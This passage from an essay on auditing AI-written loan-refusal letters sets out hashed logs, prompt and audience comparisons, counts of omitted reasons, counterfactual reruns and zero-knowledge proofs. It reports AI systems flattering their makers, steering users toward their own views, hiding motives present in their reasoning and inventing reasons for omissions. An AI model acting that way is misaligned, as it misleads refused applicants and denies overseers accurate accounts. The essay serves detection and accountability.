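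Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) asked 21 models to discuss 206 negative news stories about the seven companies that made the models. Some companies' models played down controversies about their own maker. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models. The models could argue either side with almost no trace of their own opinion, but they steered people who asked for advice towards that opinion. A test that only asks a model to argue both sides would miss this steering.

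The link to refusals is weakest here. A model that explains its own decision could favour explanations that protect that decision, but none of these studies tested this. Such aims also presumably come from training, so an audit can't cleanly separate their influence from that of training.

### An audit in five steps

An audit of the third lender would begin before anyone wrote to Petrie. When the system refuses her, the lender saves a log of the data the system used, its version and the effect of every ground. The lender then sends the auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the log. Changing the log would change the code, so the lender can keep the log private but can't rewrite it to fit the letter without the auditor being able to detect the change. If a language model made the decision, the log also needs the results of rerunning her file with facts changed.

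Next, the auditor has the explainer write sets of letters from the same logs, one with the lender's own prompt and another with a neutral prompt that asks for the grounds in order of their effect. The letters should have the same length limit, because a short letter leaves out more. The auditor also asks for separate explanations to the applicant, the lender's compliance officer and the applicant's lawyer. If the officer's version mentions the default and the applicant's does not, the explainer had the information and left it out for the applicant. In Arunkumar V's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna offered recourse about as often when writing for an audit log as when writing for the person refused, so a large gap between audiences would be a warning sign.

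The lender will usually also have an internal account of the case, such as an official's notes, a report to managers or the model's chain of thought. The auditor compares this account with the letter the lender sent. In a case that So and Imas print, a model's reasoning included the points that cancelling a research programme would secure the chief executive's bonus and that the bonus should not be the main consideration. The model's recommendation included neither point. So and Imas caution that comparing the two texts does not establish why they differ.

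An internal account can also be wrong. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts into models' reasoning, then asked the models why their answers had left something out. Its categories for the replies include honest disclosures, evasions and invented reasons. The auditor should therefore use a model's account to decide what to investigate, and check the account against the log.

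The auditor then counts which true reasons the letters drop. Suppose she takes 200 refusals with the same three grounds as Petrie's and gets these results (the figures are invented):

| Ground | Missing with the lender's prompt | Missing with the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 4% | 5% |
| Recorded default | 48% | 12% |
| Postcode | 92% | 39% |

The neutral prompt shows how much the explainer omits without encouragement. To isolate the slant, the auditor takes the rise in omissions for a ground that people could contest and subtracts the change for one that they could not:

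Default: (48 − 12) − (4 − 5) = 37 points

Postcode: (92 − 39) − (4 − 5) = 54 points

The subtraction removes the effect of anything in the lender's prompt that makes the explainer drop all grounds more often. With 200 cases, the margin of error for the default is about 9 points either way, so chance can't explain the result. The figures measure the prompt's effect, whatever the lender intended.

The count should use a fixed list of grounds from the log. Asking a language model whether a letter is manipulative is much less reliable. When Jiang and colleagues asked commercial models whether a sales reply used the customer's situation to push an option, the models were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

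Finally, the auditor tests the decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend. She reruns the system on Petrie's file with the default deleted, with the postcode changed, and with both changes. This checks whether the log is accurate. She can also run the statistical search for unstated influences on a larger set of files, because a count of dropped reasons misses any reason that was never logged.

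If the slant disappears under the neutral prompt, the lender's instructions caused it. If it remains, the auditor can give the same logs to other models. A slant found in only one model suggests a cause in its training, but to confirm that, she would need versions of the model from before and after the training, which only the developer has. To test whether the model has an aim of its own, she can change who benefits, for example by telling the explainer that a rival company's system made the decision.

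### What access the audit needs

| Step | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Fix the log | The hash at the time of the decision, and later the logs of sampled cases |
| Vary instructions and audience | The system prompt, and permission to run the same explainer with other prompts |
| Compare internal accounts | Officials' notes, internal reports and any stored reasoning |
| Count dropped reasons | The logs and the letters as sent |
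| Test the decisions | Permission to run the exact decision system on edited files |

Petrie has only her letter, so she can't take any of these steps herself. Even the lender may not have a commercial model's full reasoning, because some developers release only a summary.

*AISPA* (2026) proposes that developers submit their system prompts to independent auditors before deployment, for review against common standards on matters such as manipulation and conflicts of interest. It accepts that companies have some legitimate reasons to keep prompts private, including protection against attacks. An auditor who reads the prompt would find an instruction to mention only income, but might miss the effect of a profit objective or a reporting line because both look harmless in writing. The auditor therefore also needs to run the explainer.

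A lender may object that this exposes trade secrets. In the EU, lenders sometimes already have to show them to a data protection authority or a court, and either could appoint someone to do the tests.

### Cryptographic proofs

A lender that won't let anyone inspect its model could instead offer a mathematical proof called a zero-knowledge proof. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) defines this as a proof that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. For instance, an agency could prove that it had applied its income test correctly without publishing the details of its calculation.

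*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to explanations. The lender first publishes a commitment to its model. Like the hash of the log, the commitment hides the contents, here the model's weights, but prevents the lender from swapping them later. The lender can commit to the settings of the explanation method in the same way. When an applicant submits her data, she receives the prediction, a LIME explanation and a proof that the lender computed the explanation from the committed model. LIME needs altered copies of her file, and these depend on two random numbers, one from the lender and one from her, so the lender can't pick copies that suit it.

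In the tests, the standard version took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof and 0.12 seconds to check one. A variant that finds the nearest input with the opposite decision, and explains the model's behaviour around that input, took nearly five minutes. These times are practical for a loan. But the tested models were far smaller than a language model, which has billions of weights. The neural networks had fewer than a thousand weights, and the other models consisted of five or six decision trees. LIME also needs several hundred predictions for each explanation, and the proof has to cover them all.

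The proof would stop a lender from using one model to refuse Petrie and another to explain the refusal, or from trying different settings on her case until the result looked convenient. The lender could still choose a convenient method before committing to anything. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that their system can't detect a model trained to discriminate while producing innocent explanations. Preventing that requires a proof of how the lender trained the model, which *ZKBoost* (2026) pursues for XGBoost, a widely used type of scoring model. Even that proof would not show that the training procedure or the data were fair.

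The proof also does not show that the facts about Petrie are right. The protocol assumes that the applicant supplies her own data, but real lenders add records from elsewhere, and a model can correctly process a record of a default that never happened. The proof could help her find the mistake only if the lender showed her every input.

The proof also doesn't cover the letter, only a list of facts and weights. A language model could turn a proven list into the two sentences about Petrie's income. For anyone to check the letter against the list, the lender would have to send Petrie both or let an auditor compare them.
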